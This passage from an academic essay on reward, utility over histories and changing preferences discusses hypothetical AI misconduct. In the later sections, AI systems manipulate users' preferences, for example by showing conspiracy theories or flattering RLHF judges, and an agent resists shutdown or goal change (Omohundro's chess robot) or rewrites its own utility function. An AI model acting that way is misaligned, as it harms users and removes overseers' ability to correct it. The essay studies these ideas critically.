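so γ(coffee) = −0.2. The axiom doesn't allow a negative γ, and for good reason. Before the first cup, the agent prefers a coffee to nothing, and afterwards it prefers nothing to a coffee, so the step has reversed a ranking of futures. If we kept the formula anyway, three coffees would be worth 5 − 0.2 × 4 = 4.2. A third cup would then be worth 0.2 to an agent that hadn't wanted the second.

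Milder cases can fail too. If the second cup is worth 2, then u(coffee, coffee) = 7 and γ(coffee) = 0.4, which the axiom allows. But γ(coffee) applies to everything that follows a coffee, so a sandwich worth 3 by itself would have to be worth 1.2 after a coffee. If the agent still values the sandwich at 3, no Markov reward fits its preferences.

The problem can be solved by adding one bit to the state that records whether the agent has had coffee. The first cup then earns 5 and each later cup earns −1, with γ still at 1. Two cups earn 5 − 1 = 4, as they should, and a sandwich earns 3 whenever the agent eats it. The reward again depends only on the latest step, because the step now includes the bit. Both the designer and the agent need this record. An agent that has forgotten its first cup can't tell whether the next one will earn 5 or −1.

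This splits one outcome into two, like the repair for the dinner guest who won't take the last apple. But a single bit only separates first cups of coffee from later ones, instead of making every cup unique. How much memory the agent needs depends on its tastes. If a third cup is worse than a second, the agent has to count cups, and if the effect wears off, it has to track the time since its last one. For a goal such as keeping a total within a certain range, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires et al., 2025) adds a running total, called a stock, to the state.

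### Other routes to a Markov reward

In 2021, David Abel and colleagues asked which goals a Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the 2021 work treated a goal as a division of policies into good and bad, where a policy picks an action based only on the current state. A reward expresses the goal if every good policy has a higher expected total reward than every bad one. Abel and colleagues found goals that no Markov reward can express, and Bowling and colleagues trace these counterexamples to two causes.

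In one, the only good policy takes action 2 in the left-hand state and action 1 in the right-hand state. But an agent that takes action 2 on the left never reaches the right-hand state, so the good policy behaves exactly like a bad policy that would take action 2 in both states, and no reward can separate them. This goal conflicts with the assumption that only histories matter, because it depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. The problem therefore lies more in the goal than in the limits of rewards. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that we can always make a chosen policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each action it would take and −1 for any other. Here, that reward would make both the good policy and the bad one optimal.

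In the other counterexample, a policy is good if it takes different actions in the two states, so the better action in the second state depends on the action taken in the first. This reverses a ranking, as the first coffee does, and violates the fifth axiom. Abel and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding information to the state solves this problem too.

Silviu Pitis connected von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to reinforcement learning in 2019. He argued that a single fixed discount can't capture every preference we might consider rational, and that the discount should vary with the state and action. Bowling and colleagues count three axioms in his work beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, while Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh count two axioms and an assumption. Pitis's agent ranks pairs of a state and a policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead rank lotteries over finite sequences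 of steps, in a world where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues later ranked such lotteries without that restriction on the world.

They begin with a condition called memorylessness. If L and M are lotteries over futures that start from the agent's current state, and τ is any past that leads there, then τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M. Together with the four standard axioms, this gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything after it, so utility can be specified with two numbers for each step instead of one for each history. The multiplier can exceed 1, so a step can make the future matter more. Bowling and colleagues show that their own axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ can exceed 1, except when γ is exactly 0, which erases differences that memorylessness preserves.

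Stricter conditions give simpler utilities:

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h | What the past can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | Reverse the ranking of futures |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0 | Stretch or shrink differences between futures |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 | Shrink or erase differences |
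| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | Add a fixed amount |
| Path-obliviousness | Value of the last state minus value of the first | Nothing, except by leading to a different state |

Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the result counts, but not figure skating, where judges score the whole performance. Wentworth's number game, in which only the final number earns points, also belongs in the last row. If every policy has a well-defined value, then under memorylessness or any stricter condition, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

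### Failures that memory doesn't repair

Extra memory can't help if the agent violates the original axioms, because then there is no utility over histories to break into rewards. A goal with a constraint can violate them. Suppose a delivery company wants to maximize expected profit while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above. Plan A has a profit of 1 and a safety score of 0, plan B has 2 and −1, and plan C has 0 and 1. The company prefers A to B because B breaks the constraint. But a coin toss between B and C has an expected profit of 1 and an expected score of 0, while a toss between A and C has an expected profit of only 0.5. The company therefore prefers the toss that includes B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

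Risk aversion is a less clear-cut case. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to take another 0 or 1. It scores a policy by its average total minus 3 times the variance. Always taking 1 gives totals of 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the score is 0.75. Taking the opposite of the first amount always gives a total of 1, so the score is 1. To follow this better policy, the agent has to remember the first amount. Bowling and colleagues attribute a problem of this kind to the fifth axiom and say a larger state overcomes it.

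That is right about this choice, since a reward that can depend on the first amount makes the better policy optimal, but the agent's whole ranking still doesn't fit a reward. The agent scores a guaranteed total of 1 as 1 and a guaranteed total of 0 as 0, so it prefers the first. If each is mixed with an equal chance of 0, the first becomes a coin toss between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the second remains a guaranteed 0. The agent now prefers the second, so independence fails here too.

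Continuity is easier to give up. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) keeps the other three standard axioms and temporal γ-indifference with a fixed γ, and shows that the reward then becomes a list of numbers. The agent compares two futures by the first number and looks at the next only to break a tie. For example, a robot could always choose the future with less risk of injury, however small the difference, and consider speed only when the risks are equal. The preferences still reduce to a reward at each step, but that reward can't be a single number.

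### Finding the memory that preferences require

In the coffee example, it was easy to see what the agent had to remember. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a general method for deriving from an agent's preferences what it has to remember.

In Haskell's model, a decision maker chooses how much to consume in each of a finite number of periods. The probability of each outside event, such as a boom or a crash, depends only on the event before it. The decision maker ranks pairs made up of a history and a plan for the remaining periods. This requires comparing a plan after a traumatic history with the same plan after a happy one, the kind of comparison between contexts that the 2014 commenter doubted people could make. Haskell needs this comparison because separate rankings for each history could be completely unrelated.

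The ranking has to satisfy six axioms:

- It is complete and transitive.
- It is continuous, so small changes to a history or plan don't cause jumps in value.
- It is dynamically consistent. If the decision maker will weakly prefer one continuation to another after every possible event in the next period, they already weakly prefer the plan that contains it.
- In the final period, it agrees with a given function that assigns a value to each complete history.
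- Before the final period, consuming more now is better if it leaves the utility of every later situation unchanged.
- How the decision maker ranks risky futures doesn't depend on current consumption, as long as the utilities of those futures stay the same.

Haskell also assumes that each risky future has an equally good certain one, and that some available plan provides it. The utility of consuming c now and then following the rest of the plan is then

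U(h, plan) = W(h, c, M(h, later utilities)).

M combines the utilities of the rest of the plan after each possible event into one number. W combines that number with the value of current consumption, c. If M is an ordinary average and W adds a reward for c to the discounted value of M, the result is the familiar sum of rewards. But M can also give a number below the average to reflect caution about risk, so Haskell's decision maker need not satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

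Dynamic consistency rules out the voucher holder's preferences, because the morning and evening rankings of the same drinks conflict. It allows tastes to change in ways the earlier self already accepts, as when someone plans to have one coffee and then stop. Haskell assumes this consistency and doesn't try to show that intelligent agents will have it.

The next step is to merge histories that make no difference to what comes later. Two histories count as equivalent if they meet three conditions:

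1. They end with the same outside event.
2. The decision maker is indifferent between following any given plan after one and following it after the other.
3. They remain equivalent after any further step that is the same for both.

Haskell calls each group of equivalent histories a preference-augmented state. This state includes the latest outside event and whatever else about the past still matters. By the third condition, the next state depends only on the current state, current consumption and the next event, so the decision maker can update the state without going back to the earlier history.

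Suppose an investor becomes permanently more cautious after seeing a market crash. A plan has a utility of 10 if the next period is normal and 0 if there is a crash. Before she has seen a crash, M gives the crash outcome a weight of 0.1, so the plan is worth 9. Afterwards the weight is 0.3, and the same plan is worth 7. Over 20 periods, each either normal or a crash, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories. But if nothing else about the past affects her preferences, her memory needs only two values, to record whether a crash has ever happened.

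Haskell proves that no other adequate summary can be coarser than the merged one. Any summary that updates itself and gives the right utility for every plan must separate every pair of histories that the merged one separates, though it may also record extra details, such as the date of the first crash. A policy that uses only the merged state can do as well as any policy that uses the full history, provided that the available options depend only on that state and vary smoothly enough for a best one to exist.

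### Where the compression fails

Haskell's theorem doesn't cover the coffee drinker, although one bit of memory was enough in that example, for two reasons. First, a second coffee worth −1 violates the rule that consuming more is better, except in the final period. Second, consumption in Haskell's model can take any value from zero up to a maximum, and memory has to change continuously with it, so the tiniest sip can't switch a record from "no" to "yes". A two-valued memory can therefore store an outside event but not whether someone has drunk coffee. Haskell represents past consumption with quantities that change gradually, such as a habit level that moves part of the way towards each period's consumption.

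A memory can also consist of a single number and still keep every history distinct. In several of Haskell's examples, the decision maker's confidence or sentiment is a weighted average of its previous value and the latest event. If the weights are equal, a normal period counts as 1 and a crash as 0, then starting from 0, a crash followed by a normal period leads to 0.5, while a normal period followed by a crash leads to 0.25. After 20 periods, each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences produces a different number. If every difference in sentiment affects preferences, no two sequences are equivalent. Rounding the number would save memory, but the theorem covers only exact equivalence and doesn't measure the loss from rounding.

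The state may also need to track what the decision maker can afford. Two histories might be equivalent as far as preferences go but leave different amounts of money in the bank, so the state has to include the bank balance. Haskell also limits the results to a fixed number of periods and leaves infinite horizons to later work.

### Memory of beliefs and memory of tastes

The past can affect preferences through M, which evaluates uncertainty, or through W, which evaluates consumption and the passage of time. Haskell divides memory accordingly into beliefs and tastes. In one example, beliefs depend on sentiment, which sets the probability that the person gives to a normal period. Tastes depend on habit, and enjoyment depends on how far consumption exceeds it. Sentiment moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after a normal period and towards 0 after a crash, so from 0.5 it rises to 0.6 or falls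 to 0.4. Habit moves a fifth of the way towards consumption, so it rises from 2 to 2.4 when consumption is 4.

Deriving such a division from the merged states requires two further conditions. Haskell calls one rectangularity, which means that the same range of memories must be possible whatever the latest event is. The cautious investor doesn't meet this condition, because she may or may not remember a crash after a normal period, but she certainly remembers one just after it happens.

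The other condition is that any two memories must differ in their effect on M or W. Suppose a second investor becomes cautious only after two crashes. She evaluates consumption and risk in the current period the same way whether she has seen no crashes or one. But she has to remember which, because the next crash will make her cautious only if she has already seen one. This memory is therefore neither a belief memory nor a taste memory. In cases like these, we can still start with separate belief and taste memories and build preferences from them, but we can't use the theorem to derive them from preferences we already have.

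Even when the division works, Haskell's "beliefs" include attitudes to risk and ambiguity as well as probabilities. An investor who gives more weight to a crash might think it more likely or dread it more, and M could be the same either way. Bets on rain raised the same difficulty. The division also depends on which memories we treat as the same across different outside events, and on how we extend M and W to levels of utility that no available plan produces.

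Haskell gives an example in which the two parts are hard to separate. An anxious person's memory is a number m that rises after disasters. The person uses m as their probability of another disaster, and m also lowers their utility directly, by an amount proportional to m². If this person avoids risk, an observer might not be able to tell whether the cause is pessimism or the unpleasantness of being anxious.

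### Utility over histories in universal AI

In some theoretical models of AI, a small memory may not be enough. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent that considers a vast class of environments, each given by a program, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a utility for each history of actions and observations, to allow as wide a class of goals as possible, including those a user could specify directly.

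They write that results connecting rewards with preferences typically rest on Markov assumptions that don't apply to AIXI. The theorem by Bowling and colleagues is a partial exception, because it requires only the reward to be Markov and allows the environment to depend on the whole history. But a designer who wants AIXI to pursue goals that violate the fifth axiom still needs a utility over histories.

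Such utilities raise a problem that is easy to miss when utility is a sum of rewards. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop making predictions at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Suppose that after a certain history, AIXI assigns probability 0.4 to observing 0 and 0.4 to observing 1, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. We could interpret the missing 0.2 as the chance that the history ends there, which Wyeth and Hutter call death. The agent then needs a utility for histories that end. Or we could interpret it as ignorance about what comes next. In that case, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a method of averaging that in effect gives the missing probability to the worst continuation.

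If observing 0 leads to a utility of 10, observing 1 leads to 5, and death has a utility of 0, interpreting the missing probability of 0.2 as the chance of death gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 6. Interpreting it as ignorance, and assigning it to the worse observation, gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they find that interpreting it as ignorance can make values somewhat easier to compute.

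The usual formula for AIXI treats an ending as zero reward from then on. In one example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 2, but each use of action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step n is multiplied by 1/2ⁿ. Always choosing action 1 therefore has an expected value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 has an expected value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the safe action is better.

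If we subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 earns −2 and action 2 earns −1. Always choosing action 1 is then worth −2, and always choosing action 2 is worth −1/3. Action 2 is now better, partly because it may end the losses. Earlier work on AIXI found that agents with only negative rewards can be suicidal for this reason. With a utility over histories, the designer can choose how good or bad it is for a history to stop, instead of letting that depend on where zero falls on the reward scale.

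Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough stretch of the history settles its utility to within any margin we choose. Demski's agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. Its utility function isn't continuous, because no number of days without a press rules out a press tomorrow. Pressing the button at once is still optimal. But suppose that pressing on day n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never pressing is worth 0. Waiting one more day is always better than pressing now, but waiting forever is as bad as pressing on the first day, so no policy is optimal.

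## Whose preferences count when the environment changes them

A utility function over whole histories can describe an agent whose wants will change, but only if the agent can already rank histories in which it comes to want different things. The commenter in the 2014 discussion doubted that people can do this, and gave the example of a student who is indifferent between two colleges and flips a coin. He will fall in love and marry at whichever college he attends, but to a different person at each. It makes little sense to ask which college better satisfies the romantic preferences he has when he flips the coin, because his preference for either partner will grow out of their life together. Economists call such preferences endogenous because they result from the choices and events that a theory is trying to explain.

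The coin flip is harmless because the two lives are equally good on any view. Suppose there is also a college C, where the student would marry into a strict religious community, and suppose he knows where each college leads. He dislikes the thought of life in the community, but he would come to love it. We can give the three lives some made-up scores:

| College | Score by his present preferences | Score by the preferences that life would give him |
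|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 12 |

His present preferences favour A or B, and his later ones favour C. The axioms don't tell him which to use.

### Fixed tastes

One answer is that the student's tastes never change. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) keeps tastes fixed and explains apparent changes by consumption capital, roughly the stock of past experience that affects how much someone gets out of a good. A person who has heard a lot of opera may enjoy an evening of it more than a newcomer does, although both want enjoyment. A single function U(x, k) can represent this, where x is what the person consumes and k is their capital. For the student, k includes the years he has spent with his partner. Life in the community then scores 12 for someone with the right experience and 1 for someone without it. He will have the experience by the time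 it matters, so he should choose C.

In 2001, a critic in Mises Daily, an online magazine of free-market economics, objected that this rules out changes of taste by definition. The objection is fair if we infer capital only from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Any change of behaviour would then fit fixed tastes, just as any behaviour fits some utility function over histories. The theory predicts something only if we can measure capital separately, for example by counting hours at the opera.

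In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) accepts the fixed-tastes answer for small choices, such as which flavour of ice cream to order for later in the week, because the person wants a pleasant taste throughout. Pettigrew's brother once joked that he wouldn't learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it, even though by then he would no longer hate it.

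A constant want is harder to find behind larger changes. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but it would probably also lead her to value conformity much more. Her only constant want seems to be to get whatever she prefers at the time. We could score each moment of her life by how well it satisfies the preferences she has then, but Pettigrew sees two problems with this.

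First, it undervalues long projects. A writer may spend years wanting to have finished a novel, then stop caring about it once she has. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it isn't irrational for her to start. Second, it makes changing one's values too easy. It implies that the student should choose C because 12 is more than 10, even if he now rated life in the community at −1,000.

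The student might instead ask which preferences he would like to have. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested a similar approach in 2006. Someone who would rather not have children might wish they wanted them, and treat that wish as a reason to adopt a child. But such wishes often change along with the preferences they are about. The student would hate to become a man who loves the community, but would be glad of the change once it had happened. Pettigrew also doubts that higher-order wishes should automatically take priority. People who enjoy reality television but wish they enjoyed Handel can remove the conflict by giving up either the programmes or the wish.

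The student also can't decide by asking which choice he will later be glad he made, since he would be glad of any of the three colleges. In another of Pettigrew's cases, both options fail this test. Writing a novel would raise a woman's literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

### Averaging over selves

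Pettigrew's own answer is to treat a person as a group of selves who have to make a joint decision. Each self has its own utilities, and the person should choose by a weighted average of them, using present beliefs about what is likely to happen. Let α be the weight on the student's present self and 1 − α the weight on his later self. The scores are then:

- A or B: 5α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 5α
- C: α + 12(1 − α) = 12 − 11α

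C is better when 12 − 11α > 10 − 5α, that is, when α is below 1/3. Pettigrew supposes that Aneri values conservation work at 5 both now and later, and police work at 3 now and 10 once she has trained. She should join the police if her present self's weight is below 5/7.

This explains why the choice is difficult. A student who gives his present self no weight will accept any transformation that leaves him better satisfied, and one who gives it all the weight can never decide to outgrow his current values. But the answer depends on α, and the axioms don't determine what α should be. Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to set the weights.

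The ranking of two colleges can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. A later self scores a broad outcome, such as "married to someone from college C", by averaging over its details using that self's beliefs. If we describe the outcomes more finely, we weight those details by the student's present beliefs instead. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes so finely that no past, present or possible future self would change a score on learning more. The student would have to include every detail that any of his three later selves might care about.

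The averages also assume a common scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't provide. If we subtracted 5 from every score given by the self that C produces, C would score α + 7(1 − α) = 7 − 6α, which is below 10 − 5α for every α from 0 to 1. To rule out this shift, we need some reason to say that he would be happier in the community than with his partner from A.

Pettigrew considers several ways to put the utilities of different selves on one scale. John Harsanyi proposed that we imagine being each person and ask whether we would rather be one person with one outcome or another person with a different outcome. The student would compare being himself at college A with being the man he would become at C. L. A. Paul, a philosopher who has written about experiences that transform people, argues that we often can't imagine such future selves accurately enough.

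The zero-one rule instead gives every self's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. If we use only the three colleges, and each later self likes its own life best, each life gets a 1 from the self who lives it. The present self's scores are 1 for A and B and 0 for C, so C loses whenever the present self has any weight. The rule erases the extra happiness that was the only argument for C. Pettigrew objects that it also makes scores depend on imagination. Each time a man thought of a worse torture, his score for a lemon ice cream would rise, because it would be further from the bottom of his scale. Pettigrew concludes that none of the standard methods works for different selves, though he believes a related one does.

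If no common scale exists, the student can't average his selves' scores, and it makes no sense to say that his later preferences favour C. No single self gives both the score of 10 and the score of 12, so comparing them requires a common scale. He can use only each self's ranking of the colleges. His present self prefers A to C, and if he goes to C, his later self will prefer C to A. He can reject a college that every self thinks is worse than some other one. Otherwise he has no overall ranking, so his preferences are incomplete, as the commenter suspected.

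### An assistant that can change its user

These questions matter in practice to designers of AI systems that serve people over long periods. One influential model is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine both receive the reward R_θ, where θ represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine must infer it from the person's actions.

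Suppose the machine assigns a 60 per cent probability to its user wanting tea and 40 per cent to coffee. The right drink gives a reward of 10, the wrong one gives 0, and asking reduces the reward by 1. Serving tea has an expected reward of 6 and asking has one of 9, so the machine asks. If seeing the user reach for the teapot raises the probability of tea to 95 per cent, serving tea has an expected reward of 9.5, which is more than the 9 from asking, so asking is no longer worthwhile.

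The machine is uncertain about the user's tastes, θ, but θ stays fixed. If the kitchen has run out of coffee, the machine gets no reward for talking a coffee drinker into wanting tea, because the reward still depends on the original taste. We therefore can't use the model to work out what the machine should do if the user's tastes can change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover people whose preferences can change. The extended model, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has a set of states of the world, a set of actions for the AI, and a set Θ of cognitive states for the person. Each θ in Θ has its own reward function R_θ. A transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s while the person is in cognitive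 state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. One action can therefore change both the world and what the person wants.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and stopping turns him back. The rewards for each step are:

| Action | Judged by Bob as he starts out | Judged by Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
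| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

No policy is best by both reward functions. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

Putting θ into the state, as we did with the coffee drinker's one bit of memory, doesn't help much, because we would still have to decide whether Bob's current self or some other version of him should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once we choose a utility over complete trajectories, including the person's cognitive states, an ordinary decision process that keeps the history in its state has the same optimal policies. We can therefore express any answer to whose preferences count in this formalism, but we have to choose the answer ourselves.

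### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for the AI by testing them on Bob and several other people, including Derek, from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. The AI could motivate him to pursue it, but he would then hate the life of a poet.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the AI does with Bob | What the AI does with Derek |
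|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Shows conspiracy theories | Pushes poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry |
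| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, which the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | That of every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

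Real-time reward gives the AI an incentive to make people easier to please. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone yields 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because Bob objects at the first step but his preferences have changed by the next two. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to using this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

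They also prove a more general result about an AI that can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will make the switch. For example, if switching lowers reward by 1,000 once and then raises it by 1 a day, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 days.

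A shorter planning horizon reduces a system's incentive to influence users slowly, but it can also leave the later harm of quick influence out of account. Clickbait pleases users at first but later disillusions them, so a system that considers only the next step keeps serving it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A short-horizon system would also keep showing conspiracy theories to someone who already believed them.

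Final reward gives the AI even more freedom, because it ignores every objection the person made along the way. Even if there is only one step, the AI does best by showing Bob conspiracy theories, since the converted Bob judges that choice. With Derek, the AI pushes poetry until just before the end and then stops, so that the Derek who judges it again dreams of being a poet. Carroll and colleagues liken this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's finished answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. A model can do well by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

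Nudges, which steer people by changing how choices are presented without forbidding anything, raise a similar problem. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards, but Paul and Sunstein worry that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew has looked for an alternative test in response to this concern.

Judging outcomes by the person's initial preferences removes the direct reward for changing them, but it can produce what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, the AI will keep him one and convert him again if he drifts away. The AI protects its user's utility function much as an agent might protect its own. Judging by initial preferences can also lead the AI to change those preferences. Derek starts out wanting to be a poet, so the AI makes him one and keeps him at it, although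 he rates every step of that life at −10.

Using the preferences Derek would have had without the AI gives the same result, because he would have kept dreaming of poetry. A designer could instead favor the Derek who knows what the life is like, but that requires deciding in advance which Derek is right.

The constrained objective rules out any change to how a person's preferences develop. This avoids harm in these examples, but it would also stop a tutor from giving a pupil a love of mathematics. The objective also requires us to know how preferences would develop if the AI did nothing. "Doing nothing" is hard to define for a system that ranks posts, since every ranking shows people something.

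Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence that is clearly good. The UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

E[Σ R_θ | policy] ≥ E[Σ R_θ | inaction] for every θ in Θ.

The AI then picks a qualifying policy such that no other qualifying policy does better under one θ without doing worse under another. With Bob and Derek, only inaction qualifies. Similarly, an AI advising the student couldn't recommend college C if he would otherwise go to A, because his present self would object.

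ParetoUD may permit influence whose result is not clearly good. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. By making him anxious about dehydration, the AI can get him to aim for three and so drink two. Under each set of preferences he could have, Charlie rates this at least as highly as inaction, so ParetoUD allows it. But his rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target. The rule compares policies separately for each set of preferences θ, so it doesn't count a drop that comes from moving from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues class this case as hard to assess, and suggest that future models could let people express preferences about changes in their own preferences.

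### Bob and Diana

The case of Diana is the strongest evidence that no formula will settle the matter. She is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her problem is mathematically identical to Bob's, so any objective that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two alike. But many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

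A critic could reply that the model omits what distinguishes the cases, such as whether the AI informs people or misleads them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this omission, but they doubt that designers could gather all the relevant information and express it as rewards. Their doubt seems justified for a system as general as a social media feed, which can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

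A defender of real-time reward could also say that Bob's −100 is too small a penalty. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, the penalty should grow with the time he would spend as one. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own numbers too, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop. We would need the common scale that Pettigrew was looking for to say whose numbers are exaggerated.

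### Standards for a role

Carroll also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which proposes that preferences should not be the target of alignment at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. Other systems would follow standards that suit their social roles, so a general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Their values conflict and they might never agree on a single ranking of outcomes, but they could still agree on what a system in a given role may do.

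This approach can treat Bob and Diana differently, because a personal trainer's job includes urging people to exercise when they don't feel like it, within limits the client can set, while a news feed's job doesn't include converting its readers. The standards can also restrict the methods an AI uses, for example by forbidding deception, whatever the user later thinks of the result.

Someone still has to decide which kinds of influence each role allows, and Carroll and colleagues found that judgement difficult. The approach lets people make it one role at a time instead of looking for a formula that covers every role. The standards can also be influenced. Carroll and colleagues point out that a DR-MDP could describe a whole society whose collective preferences change. An assistant with millions of users might gradually change what they expect of a good assistant, and so change the standard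 it has to meet.

A good adviser would probably describe all three lives to the student honestly, including how each would change him, and let him choose. The adviser then doesn't have to decide which of the student's selves is right. But the student still has to decide how much weight to give a future self who would be happy in a life he doesn't want now.

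## What context-dependent utility does to predictions about power-seeking and shutdown

The student choosing a college had to decide how much weight to give the preferences he would have later. An AI system that could rewrite its own goals would face the same decision. In the best-known argument about how such a system would behave, the system considers only its current goal.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

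In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless someone designs against them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, is a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More energy, matter and computing power would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts. It would stop playing chess if it came to want something else, so it also has a reason to protect its goal.

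Suppose the robot expects to win 100 games of chess a year for ten years, but its developers plan to replace its chess goal with a checkers goal after the first year. If they do, it will win 100 games of chess in all instead of 1,000. The robot will value checkers once it has the new goal, but it decides whether to resist the change while it still values only chess, so it counts the change as a loss of 900 wins.

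The argument depends on using the present utility function to score a future in which that function is different. In the student's case, this means setting α, the weight on his present self, to 1.

Omohundro relies on the coherence argument to show that a capable agent will have a utility function to protect. On this view, a self-improving system will look for every way others could exploit it and remove all these vulnerabilities if that doesn't take too many resources. The doubts about money pumps apply to this argument for having a utility function, but they don't settle whether an agent that does have one will protect it.

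Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have an unusual goal about its own stored utility function, such as keeping the stored value at zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it doesn't expect to use. Or an agent might add a desire for revenge and show this to a potential attacker to deter an attack. In all three cases, the agent still uses its present utility function to decide whether to make the change.

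Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a formal model and found that it holds for only one of the three designs they considered. In the model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function it will have at the next step. A "realistic" agent values an action a after history h at

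Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γV_now(h′, π_next)],

where h′ is the history after the action, γ is the discount, V_now is the value of the rest of the future by the present function, and π_next is the policy the agent will follow once the modification takes effect. A "hedonistic" agent scores each step by the function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now.

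Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. The agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives 1 to everything. To put numbers on this, suppose it scores 0.5 per step if it keeps playing properly, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that it can type the command while making its current move as usual, but from then on would play carelessly and score 0.1 per step by the original function.

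| Agent | Function that scores the future | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it might do so by accident and ruin its play. Only the realistic agent foresees that its later self would then not care about chess and evaluates that outcome with its current utility function, which values chess, so it keeps its goal.

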